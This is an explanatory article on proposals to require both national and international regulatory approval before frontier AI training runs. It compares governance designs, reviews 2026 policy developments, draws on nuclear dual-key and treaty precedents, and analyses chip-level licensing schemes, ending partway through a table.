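# Dual-key approval of frontier AI training runs by national and international regulators

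## What dual-key approval means and where it stands

Dual-key approval is a proposed rule under which a developer could start a very large AI training run only after both its national regulator and an international agency had agreed to it. The name comes from locks that open only when two people turn separate keys. As of December 2026, no government or treaty applies such a rule to AI, though some proposals come close and governments are arguing about several of its parts.

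A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. Over weeks or months, specialised chips in a data centre adjust the numbers that make up the model until it does well on its training material. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times its figure of 2 × 10²¹ for GPT-2, which came four years earlier.

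A compute threshold is a point on that scale above which extra rules apply. Regulators care about what a model can do, and the number of operations is only a rough proxy for that. They use it because, as Belfield explains, people often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, whereas the developer knows the size of a run before it begins. But a more efficient algorithm may produce a dangerous model from a run below the threshold, and Belfield concedes that his proposals become "much less motivating" if such algorithms arrive or if developers learn to spread a run over many sites.

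Pre-approval makes a training run unlawful until a regulator consents to it. Notification is a weaker requirement, since the developer only has to tell the government its plans. Belfield expects companies to notify at first, later to submit a risk assessment, and eventually to wait for permission, as they already must for rocket launches and some hazardous biological experiments. The application would include evidence about the capabilities the developer expects, its protections against theft and its plans for testing. However the rule is drafted, the reviewer has to judge a forecast and a plan, because the model does not exist yet. But pre-approval lets the regulator stop a project early, which matters because a finished model can leak or do damage inside the company before anyone offers it for sale.

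Under dual-key approval, a frontier AI training run needs the consent of both the home regulator, which is the national authority with jurisdiction over the developer or the data centre, and a treaty body. The home regulator's power to block a run by withholding consent is the national key, and the treaty body's is the international key. Neither authority can override the other's refusal, so all of the rule's benefit has to come from stopping dangerous runs that one authority would have allowed. Much of its downside comes from harmless runs that one of them wrongly blocks.

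To compare designs, suppose a company in country A plans a 90-day training run of slightly more than 10²⁷ operations, about fifty times as many as GPT-4 used. The run needs roughly 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴, about as many as Nvidia's H100, the company needs some 320,000 chips, and a data centre that large would be easy to notice. The company and the data centre are both in A, so A is clearly the home state. A's regulator holds the national key. An international agency holds the other, and country B, A's main rival in AI, sits on the agency's board.

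### Other places to put the veto

A one-page table published in 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, contains most of the alternatives. It sorts AI systems into four classes, the first three based on a classification by the developer Anthropic. For each of the upper two classes, it gives a number of operations alongside a description of capability. At 10²⁶ operations, described as a potential for major harm, the developer needs the national authority with jurisdiction to pre-approve its safety plan. At 10²⁷, described as a potential to match human experts at all economically valuable cognitive work, the pre-approval must come from an international agency.

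The table puts each system in one class with its own requirements, and the top row no longer includes the national authority. For the example run, the international agency therefore decides, and A's regulator has no formal say over training. The rows could be read as cumulative, since any run that passes 10²⁷ has also passed 10²⁶, which would require both approvals. But a rule that needed both would have to name both. The Institute's scheme requires a national licence at the lower threshold and an international licence at the higher one, but it never clearly requires both for the same run.

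The same table has a separate column for deployment, the stage at which people start to use the model. At 10²⁶, national authorities "wherever the model can be used" must approve an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a permitted level. This is approval by every market, and it hands out far more keys than two. They fit a different lock, though. If B refuses, the company in A loses B's customers, but the training has already happened and the model sits on servers in A, where someone may steal it. (At 10²⁷ the agency takes over here too, and must certify a formal proof that the model meets its specification, down to a kill switch that nobody can remove.)

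Jurisdictional certification applies the international check to a country's regulatory system. In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation which, as Belfield describes it, would monitor and certify whole jurisdictions. The precedents are the United Nations agencies for civil aviation and shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Such an organisation would assess whether A has adequate rules and competent inspectors. It would not review the example run itself, so one bad decision by a good regulator would receive no outside check.

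Belfield's own design comes closer to dual-key approval, though each run would need advance approval only from its home country's regulator. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would write common standards, monitor firms and data centres, promote access to the technology, and perhaps eventually send inspectors. A companion treaty, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would forbid the sale of advanced chips to any state whose regulatory regime the agency had not certified.

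If A's regulator approves the example run in breach of the common standards, the agency can report it and A may lose its chip imports, but a 90-day run could easily finish before then. The threat would also do little to deter a state that controls the chip supply itself. That is an awkward gap, because Belfield's treaty relies on American export controls. Still, he places monitoring projects and certifying jurisdictions on a spectrum. Monitoring and a veto also lie on a spectrum, so an agency with inspectors on site and the backing of a chip embargo would hold something close to a key.

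| Design | Whose consent the example run needs before it starts | What the international body can do about the run |
|---|---|---|
| National licence alone | A's regulator | Nothing |
| International licence alone (Future of Life Institute, from 10²⁷) | The agency | Refuse it |
| Approval in every market | Nobody's; each country decides later on use | Nothing |
| Certification of national regimes (Trager and colleagues) | A's regulator, if A's law requires a licence | Withdraw A's certificate |
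| National approval with international monitoring (Belfield) | A's regulator | Inspect and report; under the companion treaty, bring about a loss of chip imports |
| Dual-key approval | A's regulator and the agency | Refuse it |

### Why two keys, and why perhaps not

The argument for two keys rests on each regulator having a weakness. A's regulator belongs to a government that may treat the company's success as a national interest. The profits and military advantage from the example run go mostly to A, while an accident could hurt people anywhere. Even an honest regulator answers only to A's public.

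The American testing centre, a small division of the Commerce Department that assesses the safety of new AI systems, shows how little protection a national body can have from political pressure. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), citing two anonymous former officials, described a White House request that the centre's officials report informally to one of the president's offices. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the centre would soften its findings, while others thought closeness to the president might bring it money and standing. Nobody has shown that the White House altered a finding, and the centre does not license anything. But a licensing body in that position would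 be poorly placed to act as the only check on a training run that its government badly wanted to succeed.

Foreigners have no say in a national decision, whether it permits or restricts. In June 2026, an American decision alone cut off Europeans' access to two Anthropic models, as the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament.

An international agency has the opposite problem. It has no police or courts, and it cannot enter a data centre without A's permission. An international licence alone, as in the top row of the Institute's table, would bind the company only as far as A chose to enforce it. Under a dual-key rule, A's own law would require both consents, so A's inspectors and judges would enforce the agency's refusal. That is a real gain, although A could repeal the law.

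Rivalry between states is another reason for dual-key approval. Belfield expects states to want assurance that others are not undercutting the common standard. B is more likely to restrain its own companies if it can see that A's face the same test, and it learns more from inspecting the actual run than from a certificate for A's regime. Some developers have asked for something similar. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. It is easier, though, for a company to endorse a power to slow all developers than one to refuse its own next run.

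Komaitis (2026) argues in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that no global body should hold such power. He points to the internet, where separate organisations took on technical standards, addresses and names, and none of them runs the whole. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, incident-response teams multiplied in different countries and sectors, and from 1990 they could share what they knew through a forum called FIRST. Engineers did not set up a world authority for security. Komaitis wants AI evaluation to grow in the same way, through national institutes whose methods and results others can compare. He worries that governments will otherwise depend on the companies, or on someone else's assessment, for the facts they need to regulate.

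Komaitis seems right about expertise, and his point counts against a form of dual-key approval in which an under-staffed agency signs whatever the home regulator sends it. It is a weaker objection to the veto itself. A dual-key rule leaves national institutes in place and could draw on the network he describes, but no one in that network can refuse a run. FIRST helps its members repair damage and warn one another, which suits software flaws that turn up after release, but the question about the example run comes before there is anything to repair. Komaitis also grants that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and without that concentration a check on a handful of runs would not be practicable.

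Belfield reports three older objections to the comparison with nuclear energy: that states do not agree on the danger as they did when they founded the IAEA in 1957, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed anyway. He answers the second well, at least for training, because a run that occupies hundreds of thousands of chips is as physical as a uranium enrichment plant, even though anyone can copy the trained model. On the third, he cites assessments that the IAEA has had real success in building consensus on safeguards and detecting violations. The first is the hardest to answer. Belfield hoped that test results would bring governments to a common view of the risk. Two years later, governments talk about the risk in much more similar terms, but the largest of them rejects global rules anyway.

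The political objection is that a vote on the example run would let B learn about A's most valuable project and delay it. A government that believes it is ahead has little reason to accept this unless it fears its rival's runs, or its own company's, more than delay. The case for an international key therefore depends on a judgement about how dangerous such runs are, whatever the voting rule.

### The position in December 2026

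Nearly all official activity so far concerns the release of models and leaves the start of training alone.

In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models (the most capable ones) before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The administration finalised the details in August but had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the result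 a de facto licensing system, and lists as an open question whether it bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If Conner's label is fair, the US government already has something like a national key over release.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make review compulsory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before first deployment. The agency would have 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The bill is with House committees. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech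 Policy Roundup*, judge that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear.

The White House has relied on a voluntary accord with six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the signatories agreed that each company would have an external auditor by the end of the year, and set a target of 31 January for an independent board committee to review compliance. The companies hire the auditors themselves, so the auditors do not amount to a home regulator.

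The boldest text abroad is President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September. Its first signatories were 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya. They ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluation, and ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. By mid-October, Komaitis counted more than 30 signatory countries.

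That institution would fall well short of an international key because it would only convene states. A model crosses a capability threshold during or after training, so states would meet only after the run had produced what the reviewers feared. The call is also not binding, and according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it neither creates an agency nor sets any thresholds. It is at least as important that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed as of 22 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. A dual-key treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries where its keys would matter most.

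Trump has since stated the American position, speaking at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He added that it has "some bad elements" and needs watching. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and to keep AI under human control. Xi's language was warmer, but it does not commit China to outside review of its own training runs.

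In September, the United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a line for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no mention of this in the written statements. Comparing how they test models would give the two governments a little of what an agency would need, without requiring either to concede anything about consent.

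Britain is seeking a position between the call and the American refusal. At the UN in September, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026) reported. On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and set the leaders' summit of 27 and 28 November 2027 as its date. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four safeguards: human control with the ability to intervene, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage those risks, and public benefit. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish draft technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

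The compact is so far only a British proposal, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan notes. The newspaper reports that Britain wants international agreement on how much risk is acceptable while companies develop and operate their models, and does not want to halt AI development. These limits would cover training, unlike the September call's demand for testing before deployment, but none of the four safeguards would let anyone refuse a training run.

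## Locks that need two keys, from missiles to AI chips

The idea of two keys comes from nuclear weapons. Its best-known form is the two-person rule, under which nobody can launch a weapon alone. The crews of America's silo-based intercontinental Minuteman missiles follow the rule in these steps.

When two officers in a missile control centre receive a launch order, they must compare its code with the code in a sealed envelope. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. If both agree that the codes match, each puts a launch key into a switch and they turn the keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another control centre must then do the same, so a launch takes four people and four keys.

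These checks establish that a launch order is genuine, but not that it is sensible. When Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, the Air Force discharged him. The president alone decides whether to launch, with no second key. Similarly, a training licence with two signatures would show that two authorities had approved a run, but not how carefully either had reviewed it.

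### Thor and the two governments

Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles under Project Emily. Thor could reach the Soviet Union from eastern England but not from the United States. The Royal Air Force operated the missiles at 20 stations, with three at each. The warheads stayed in American custody because American law did not allow the government to hand them over.

If the Americans had kept all the warheads at one base in Suffolk, the missiles would have needed up to 57 hours to become operational. The two governments instead settled on a dual key, which cut the launch time to 15 minutes. The RAF's key started the missile and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could use the missiles for a nuclear strike without the other.

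The second key let Thor missiles be readied for launch sooner, though people tend to think of a second key as a source of delay. American consent was a condition of having the warheads, and the alternative to a second key was to fetch them from Suffolk.

A Minuteman crew serves one air force under one president. The two-person rule guards against a disloyal or mistaken officer, and everyone in the command wants both officers to turn their keys when the order is genuine. Launching a Thor missile required keys from two governments, which could honestly want different things. Britain saw the missiles as a step towards an independent deterrent, while the United States saw them as an addition to its own Strategic Air Command. If Washington had told its officers not to turn their keys, the arrangement would have been working as intended.

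Dual-key approval of training runs resembles the arrangements for Thor missiles, which Britain and the United States both had to agree to launch, and for air strikes in Bosnia, which the UN and NATO both had to approve. The national regulator and the international agency are supposed to have different interests, so the long record of the two-person rule is weak evidence for dual-key approval. Armed forces can train two officers to agree reliably about a code, but we can infer little from that about two governments that disagree about a risk.

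During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the RAF had 59 of its 60 Thor missiles ready to fire within 15 minutes. US Strategic Air Command went to its second-highest state of alert on 24 October. RAF Bomber Command raised its alert three days later, to the equivalent of one level lower, so the two countries holding keys to the same missiles were at different levels of alert. The crisis ended without showing what would happen if one government wanted to fire and the other did not.

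The American veto also covered only what America had supplied. The RAF received its first British atomic bomb in 1953, and Britain needed no American key to use it. Countries that export nuclear material can likewise attach consent rights to it because they are the supplier. An international AI agency would supply nothing, so it would have no similar leverage over a training run unless somebody built its key into the chips.

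### Coded locks, and whether a run must always start

A permissive action link is a lock on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, many of which were in allied countries whose stability worried U.S. officials. For some early models, two people each knew only half of the code. Later models disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

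A coded lock lets the key-holder control the use of a weapon from a distance. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its soil but could not operate the weapons, because Russia controlled the locks and the command system. Remote control also makes countries suspicious of locks they did not design. When the United States considered sharing the technology with Pakistan, the Pakistanis worried that it might contain a hidden kill switch.

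The American military resisted the locks for years, partly because it feared that they would malfunction in a crisis. The locks help prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, but they also make it less certain that the weapon will fire when authorized, as deterrence requires. Bruce Blair, a nuclear safety expert, said that Strategic Air Command was so worried about missing codes that it set those for the Minuteman force to eight zeros, and that launch checklists included a check of that setting until 1977. The Air Force later told a congressional committee that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, but that statement does not quite contradict Blair's account.

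A missile must always launch when properly ordered to, but a training run has no real equivalent of this requirement. Nobody needs to begin the example run within 15 minutes of an order. If the run is delayed, the company loses money and perhaps a lead over its competitors, but a run that a regulator wrongly blocks in March can usually start in May. A lock on training can therefore give much higher priority to preventing unauthorized starts than a lock on a missile can. A government that believed its rival was weeks away from a decisive advantage would reject this reasoning and see a withheld signature much as Strategic Air Command saw a missing code.

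Keeping chips working matters more once models are in use, because the chips that train models can also run AI services that a hospital or power company depends on. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how governments could use locks on AI chips, suggests separating research chips from those that serve users. The veto would cover the research chips, and the others would fall back on a basic set of rules that kept ordinary services running. According to the study, this fallback would be very hard to build into early versions.

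### A licence with two signatures

The proposed lock for AI chips relies on digital signatures. A signer keeps one very large number secret (the private key) and publishes a related number (the public key). Anyone with the public key can check that a message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has changed it since.

Petrie (2024) describes a simple version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. Each licence is a small file containing the ID number of one chip, the licence's own serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. A regulator signs the file, and the chip's built-in software checks the signature using the regulator's public key, which it already contains. The software also checks that the licence is new and meant for that chip, then adds the allowance to a meter that counts down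 while the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops until its owner supplies another licence. The owner can request the file by email, so the chip needs no internet connection.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at about 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would use these up in just under a week. The example run, which uses 320,000 chips for 90 days, would need about 14 licences per chip, or some 4.5 million in all. Officials would decide once, and computers would sign the licences. The size of the allowance determines how long a run can continue after a regulator changes its mind.

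Consent has to expire because the owner of a data centre controls which messages reach the chips and could block an order to stop. A licence runs out without any message, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report that the British research funder ARIA commissioned.

Petrie's simple licence switches a chip on or off regardless of what it is doing, so it can't block large training runs without also blocking smaller jobs. The later report proposes a tamper-proof case that holds the AI chip and a second, supervising processor. All data going in or out passes through the supervising processor, which records how many operations went into each piece of a model. The record travels with the piece to the next chip, and the sum of the records gives the size of the run. Small jobs could then run freely, while a job that reached 10²⁷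 operations would stop unless the chips held a licence for that run.

The report describes something very close to dual-key approval. It says that such licences might need signatures from all or a majority of a set of governments, and gives "large new training runs" as an example of something several states might have to approve. It also describes a looser rule that requires a signature from only one of several governments, which would protect a company from a hostile government but wouldn't protect anyone from a reckless one.

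### Lost keys and refusing signers

If the chips require signatures from both A's regulator and the agency, the scheme is two-of-two. A two-of-three scheme adds another key-holder and accepts any two signatures. Petrie suggested requiring multiple signatures, perhaps from two-thirds of an approved group of regulators, to protect against a leaked key.

Suppose that each key has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year and a separate 1% chance of being stolen. Under a two-of-two rule, losing either key stops licensing, which has a chance of 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Forging a license requires stealing both keys, which has a chance of 0.01², or 0.01%. Under a two-of-three rule, stopping licensing requires losing at least two keys, and forging a license requires stealing at least two. Each has a chance of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The third key therefore makes an accidental shutdown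 far less likely and forgery slightly more likely. These figures assume that the failures are independent, which is doubtful if all the keys are on similar equipment.

| Signing rule | Chance that lost keys stop licensing | Chance that thieves can forge a licence | Can one authority block a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 1% | Yes, the only one |
| Two-of-two | 2% | 0.01% | Yes, either |
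| Two-of-three | 0.03% | 0.03% | No |
| Two-of-two, with each authority's key shared among three officers, any two of whom can sign | 0.06% | Below 0.00001% | Yes, either |

The weakness of a two-of-three rule is that two signers can override the third. If an ally of A holds the third key, A's regulator and the ally can license the example run over the agency's objection, so the international key is no longer a veto. If B holds it, B and the agency can approve a run that A's regulator has rejected, although A could still forbid the run by law. In general, when a licence needs k of n signatures, a group can block it only by holding more than n − k of the keys. *International Security Applications* expects major states to insist on that many keys, because the others could otherwise combine against them.

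The arrangement in the last row of the table handles lost keys better. It applies something like the Minuteman rule within each authority and the Thor rule between them. One officer can lose a key or refuse to sign without blocking approval, but each authority keeps its veto.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is mostly about changes to the rules on the chips. Requiring every state to approve a new restriction lets the least worried state block it, whereas requiring every authority to approve a training run lets the most worried one block the run. A treaty that required unanimity for both would make large runs hard to start, and would make it just as hard to lower the threshold above which a run counts as large.

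The study also considers a signer who refuses in order to extract concessions. Its rule updates expire after, say, three months, and a majority of the signers can extend the old rules when they cannot all agree on new ones. With only two signers, the nearest equivalent is to require both signatures to start the example run but only one to renew its licence. The agency could not then demand concessions by threatening to block a half-finished run. But it also could not stop the run if early tests went badly, because A's regulator could renew the licence alone. The study adds that giving every major stakeholder a veto could be justified, given what AI development might mean for everyone.

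### How far the hardware had got by late 2026

The chips in this scheme remained a proposal. In April, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and judged on-chip metering technically plausible, but found no working prototype. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, which would put wide deployment between late 2031 and 2034, counting from his paper. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise concludes that full on-chip governance is not yet available for most hardware.

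In 2024, Petrie thought a software update might let existing chips support his simple design within a year. That design would be cheaper and much weaker than the lock rival states would need, and it would not withstand physical attack. Each state would also want proof that the other had not hidden a back door in the lock. Pakistan once had the same worry. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design and letting experts take sample chips apart. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, expert estimates for hardware that states could use to check on each other range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Because these estimates vary so widely, a treaty should not depend on the chips being ready by a particular date.

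Congress has been working on a more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, to prevent smuggling to China. The American chip industry's association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

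By December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed the package. Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its own tracking tool. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 processors, about a third as many as the example run needs.

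The Chip Security Act would do little to support a national or an international key. The committee text that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* applies to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so if A were the United States, the act would not cover chips in A's own data centres. It also would not let anyone switch a chip off. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). If it passed, that bill would provide the first of the two keys.

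### What the law can do without special chips

Two authorities can sign an ordinary document as easily as a chip licence, and a person or company can check it instead of the chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the company that rents out the computers verifies the notice before granting access. The board considers this technically feasible. A dual-key law could require the same company to check for two signed approvals and penalise it for granting access without them. This works less well where the developer owns its data centre, because the developer would be checking its own approvals, so A's regulator would need inspectors on site.

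At 700 watts each, the example run's chips would draw about 224 megawatts before cooling, and inspectors could see this load on the site's electricity meter. Ansari rates power monitoring and cloud companies' billing records as usable today, although power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation. Software that analyses a cluster's activity has identified training with 95% accuracy, but on systems where nobody was trying to hide it. Regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain have so far relied on developers' own figures for the size of a run, with no independent technical check.

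With these tools, A could fine a company that trained without both approvals, obtain a court order to shut down the run, and forbid the sale of the resulting model. They would not constrain A's own government, which can decline to prosecute. The American officer at a Thor site could prevent a nuclear launch by doing nothing, whereas the agency's refusal would stop the example run only if officials in A acted on it.

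## What the national and the international reviewer each decide

A dual-key law has to specify what each authority must find before it consents. It could require both to judge whether the run is acceptably safe, and let either refuse on any safety ground. Or it could give each its own list of issues to examine, with A's regulator covering the company and its data centre and the agency covering dangers to the rest of the world.

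If both sets of reviewers apply the same test, both look for every hazard, whereas separate lists can leave a hazard to only one of them. But the developer then goes through two full reviews, and B's representative on the agency's board has the most reasons to refuse. A short list reduces those reasons and makes a refusal easier to challenge, because the agency has to name the requirement that the company failed.

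Two authorities can easily share a test when the test is a measurement. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a design for AI licensing that borrows from American aircraft certification, cites a rule that a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet upwards. Two inspectors with the same aircraft should get the same answer. Nobody has such a figure for loss of control, the hazard that people become unable to direct an AI system or shut it down. Two authorities applying the same words to the example run would each have to make their own judgement, and might disagree about what the words meant. Two treaties instead divide the question, one by subject and the other by how far the danger spreads.

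### Two permits for one animal

CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, requires permits from both the exporting and the importing country before anyone can ship a specimen of the most endangered species across a border. Article III, in InforMEA's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora*, sets different conditions for each permit. The exporting country's scientists must advise that the export will not harm the species' survival. Its officials must be satisfied that nobody broke its wildlife laws to obtain the specimen, that a live animal will travel with as little risk of injury or cruelty as possible, and that the importing country has granted a permit.

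In the importing country, scientists must advise that the purpose of the import will not harm the species' survival. If the animal is alive, they must also be satisfied that the recipient can house and care for it. Officials must be satisfied that the use is not primarily commercial.

The treaty assigns most of these questions to the country that can check the answer. The exporting country can find out how the animal was caught, and the importing country can visit its future enclosure. The treaty also requires the import permit to be granted before the export permit. Without a similar rule for AI, A's regulator and the agency could each wait for the other to decide first.

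The question of the species' survival is harder to divide between the two countries, because scientists in both consider it. According to a CITES conference paper, the exporting country's scientists judge the effect of the export and the importing country's scientists judge the purpose of the import. For hunting trophies, a CITES resolution recommends that the importing country's scientists accept the exporting country's finding of no harm unless scientific data contradict it. This avoids duplicate work where the exporting country knows its own wildlife best. But an international AI agency that accepted country A's findings on catastrophic risk would not check A's bias towards its own company.

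CITES does not require the second permit for species that are not yet threatened but could become so. The importing country only has to see the export permit. A dual-key rule could similarly leave training runs between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations to the home regulator.

### Euratom and the French nuclear tests of 1995

The Euratom Treaty governs nuclear energy among members of the European Union. Its Article 34, in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), applies when a member state plans "particularly dangerous experiments". The state must take extra health and safety measures and first obtain the European Commission's opinion on them. If the effects are liable to reach another member state's territory, the state also needs the Commission's assent. Someone therefore has to decide whether the experiment is particularly dangerous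 and whether its effects may cross a border before it is clear if the Commission has a veto.

On 13 June 1995, France announced a new series of nuclear tests at Mururoa atoll in French Polynesia. The nearest territory of another member state was Britain's Pitcairn Island, about 800 km away. According to the Court of First Instance's *Marie-Thérèse Danielsson, Pierre Largenteau and Edwin Haoa v Commission* (1995), French and Commission experts met on 25 August, and France carried out the first test on 5 September. The next day the Commission's president, Jacques Santer, told the European Parliament that the Commission could not yet say whether Article 34 applied. CORDIS's *Commission publishes draft report on French nuclear tests* reports that the environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, wrote to France regretting that it had tested before sending the relevant documents and before the two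 sides had finished discussing an inspection.

Commission inspectors visited from 18 to 29 September, but France kept them out of some monitoring facilities. France carried out the second test on 1 October, hours after the inspectors got home, according to European Sources Online. A draft Commission letter quoted by The Independent demanded the missing data within five days and before any further test. More French data arrived on 17 October. The Commission reached a decision on 23 October, 48 days after the first test and four days before the third.

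The Commission decided that an experiment was particularly dangerous if it posed a perceptible risk of exposing workers or the public to significant radiation. It concluded that the French tests posed no such risk, even on the worst assumptions, and that Article 34 therefore did not apply, so it neither gave nor refused its assent.

The Commission may have been right about the radiation. A European research institute in Karlsruhe had supported the last batch of French data, and the Commission considered the opposing evidence tentative. The procedure was weaker. France needed assent only if the tests met the definition of danger, so an unfinished review did not delay them, and the Commission depended on France for much of the evidence about whether they met it.

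People outside the two governments had little influence. Three residents of Tahiti asked the court to suspend the Commission's decision, but the court's president dismissed the request because the decision affected them no differently from anyone else in Polynesia. Five days before the decision, Britain's government told Parliament that it had received no formal communication from the Commission on the subject, according to Hansard's *Nuclear tests*. European Sources Online reported that France later promised to end its test series three months early, but Article 34 had not required it to.

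The definition of danger was also narrow. The residents feared landslides and tidal waves as well as leaks, but the Commission replied that Article 34 covered only the effects of radiation on health. A list of hazards for an AI agency could have the same defect. If it contained only biological and cyber attacks, the agency could not refuse the example run over any other danger.

France also argued that the treaty's health and safety rules did not cover military activities. The Commission disagreed, as did the European Parliament in a resolution reproduced by PNND. Ten years later, the Court of Justice agreed with France in a case about waste from a British navy training reactor, which Times Higher Education's *Commission's case against UK* (2005) dates to 12 April 2005. According to InforMEA's summary of the judgment, the treaty contained no exceptions to protect national defence, so the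 judges inferred that it had never covered military activities. An AI treaty that did not mention military training runs might be read the same way.

A dual-key rule can avoid the first of these problems by basing the agency's jurisdiction on the number of operations in the training run. The review could then begin without anyone first having to establish a danger. The company would also have a reason to hand over its evidence promptly, because the run would be unlawful until the agency consented.

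### Dividing the questions about a training run

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, identify four factors that give states a reason to regulate AI together. Harm can cross borders, companies can move to wherever the rules are weakest, some governments are much less able to regulate than others, and national rules need to work with one another. Cross-border harm is the strongest argument of the four for a veto over a particular run. States can address much of the other three with common standards and shared experts.

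On that basis, A's regulator would judge the developer's fitness, the security of the site, liability for damage and compliance with A's other laws. The agency would judge the risk of catastrophe beyond A's borders, the risk of loss of control, and compliance with any agreed limit on the compute a run may use. Bank licensing in the euro area is split similarly, with the national supervisor applying national law before the European Central Bank decides.

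| Subject | What A's regulator would require of the example run | What the agency would require | Does the subject divide cleanly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fitness | Competent managers, an honest safety record, enough money to stop safely | Nothing | Mostly, though the agency also relies on the developer's honesty |
| Liability | Insurance or reserves to pay for damage | Nothing, unless the treaty covers foreign victims | Mostly |
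| Other domestic law | Compliance with rules on data, copyright, planning and power supply | Nothing | Yes |
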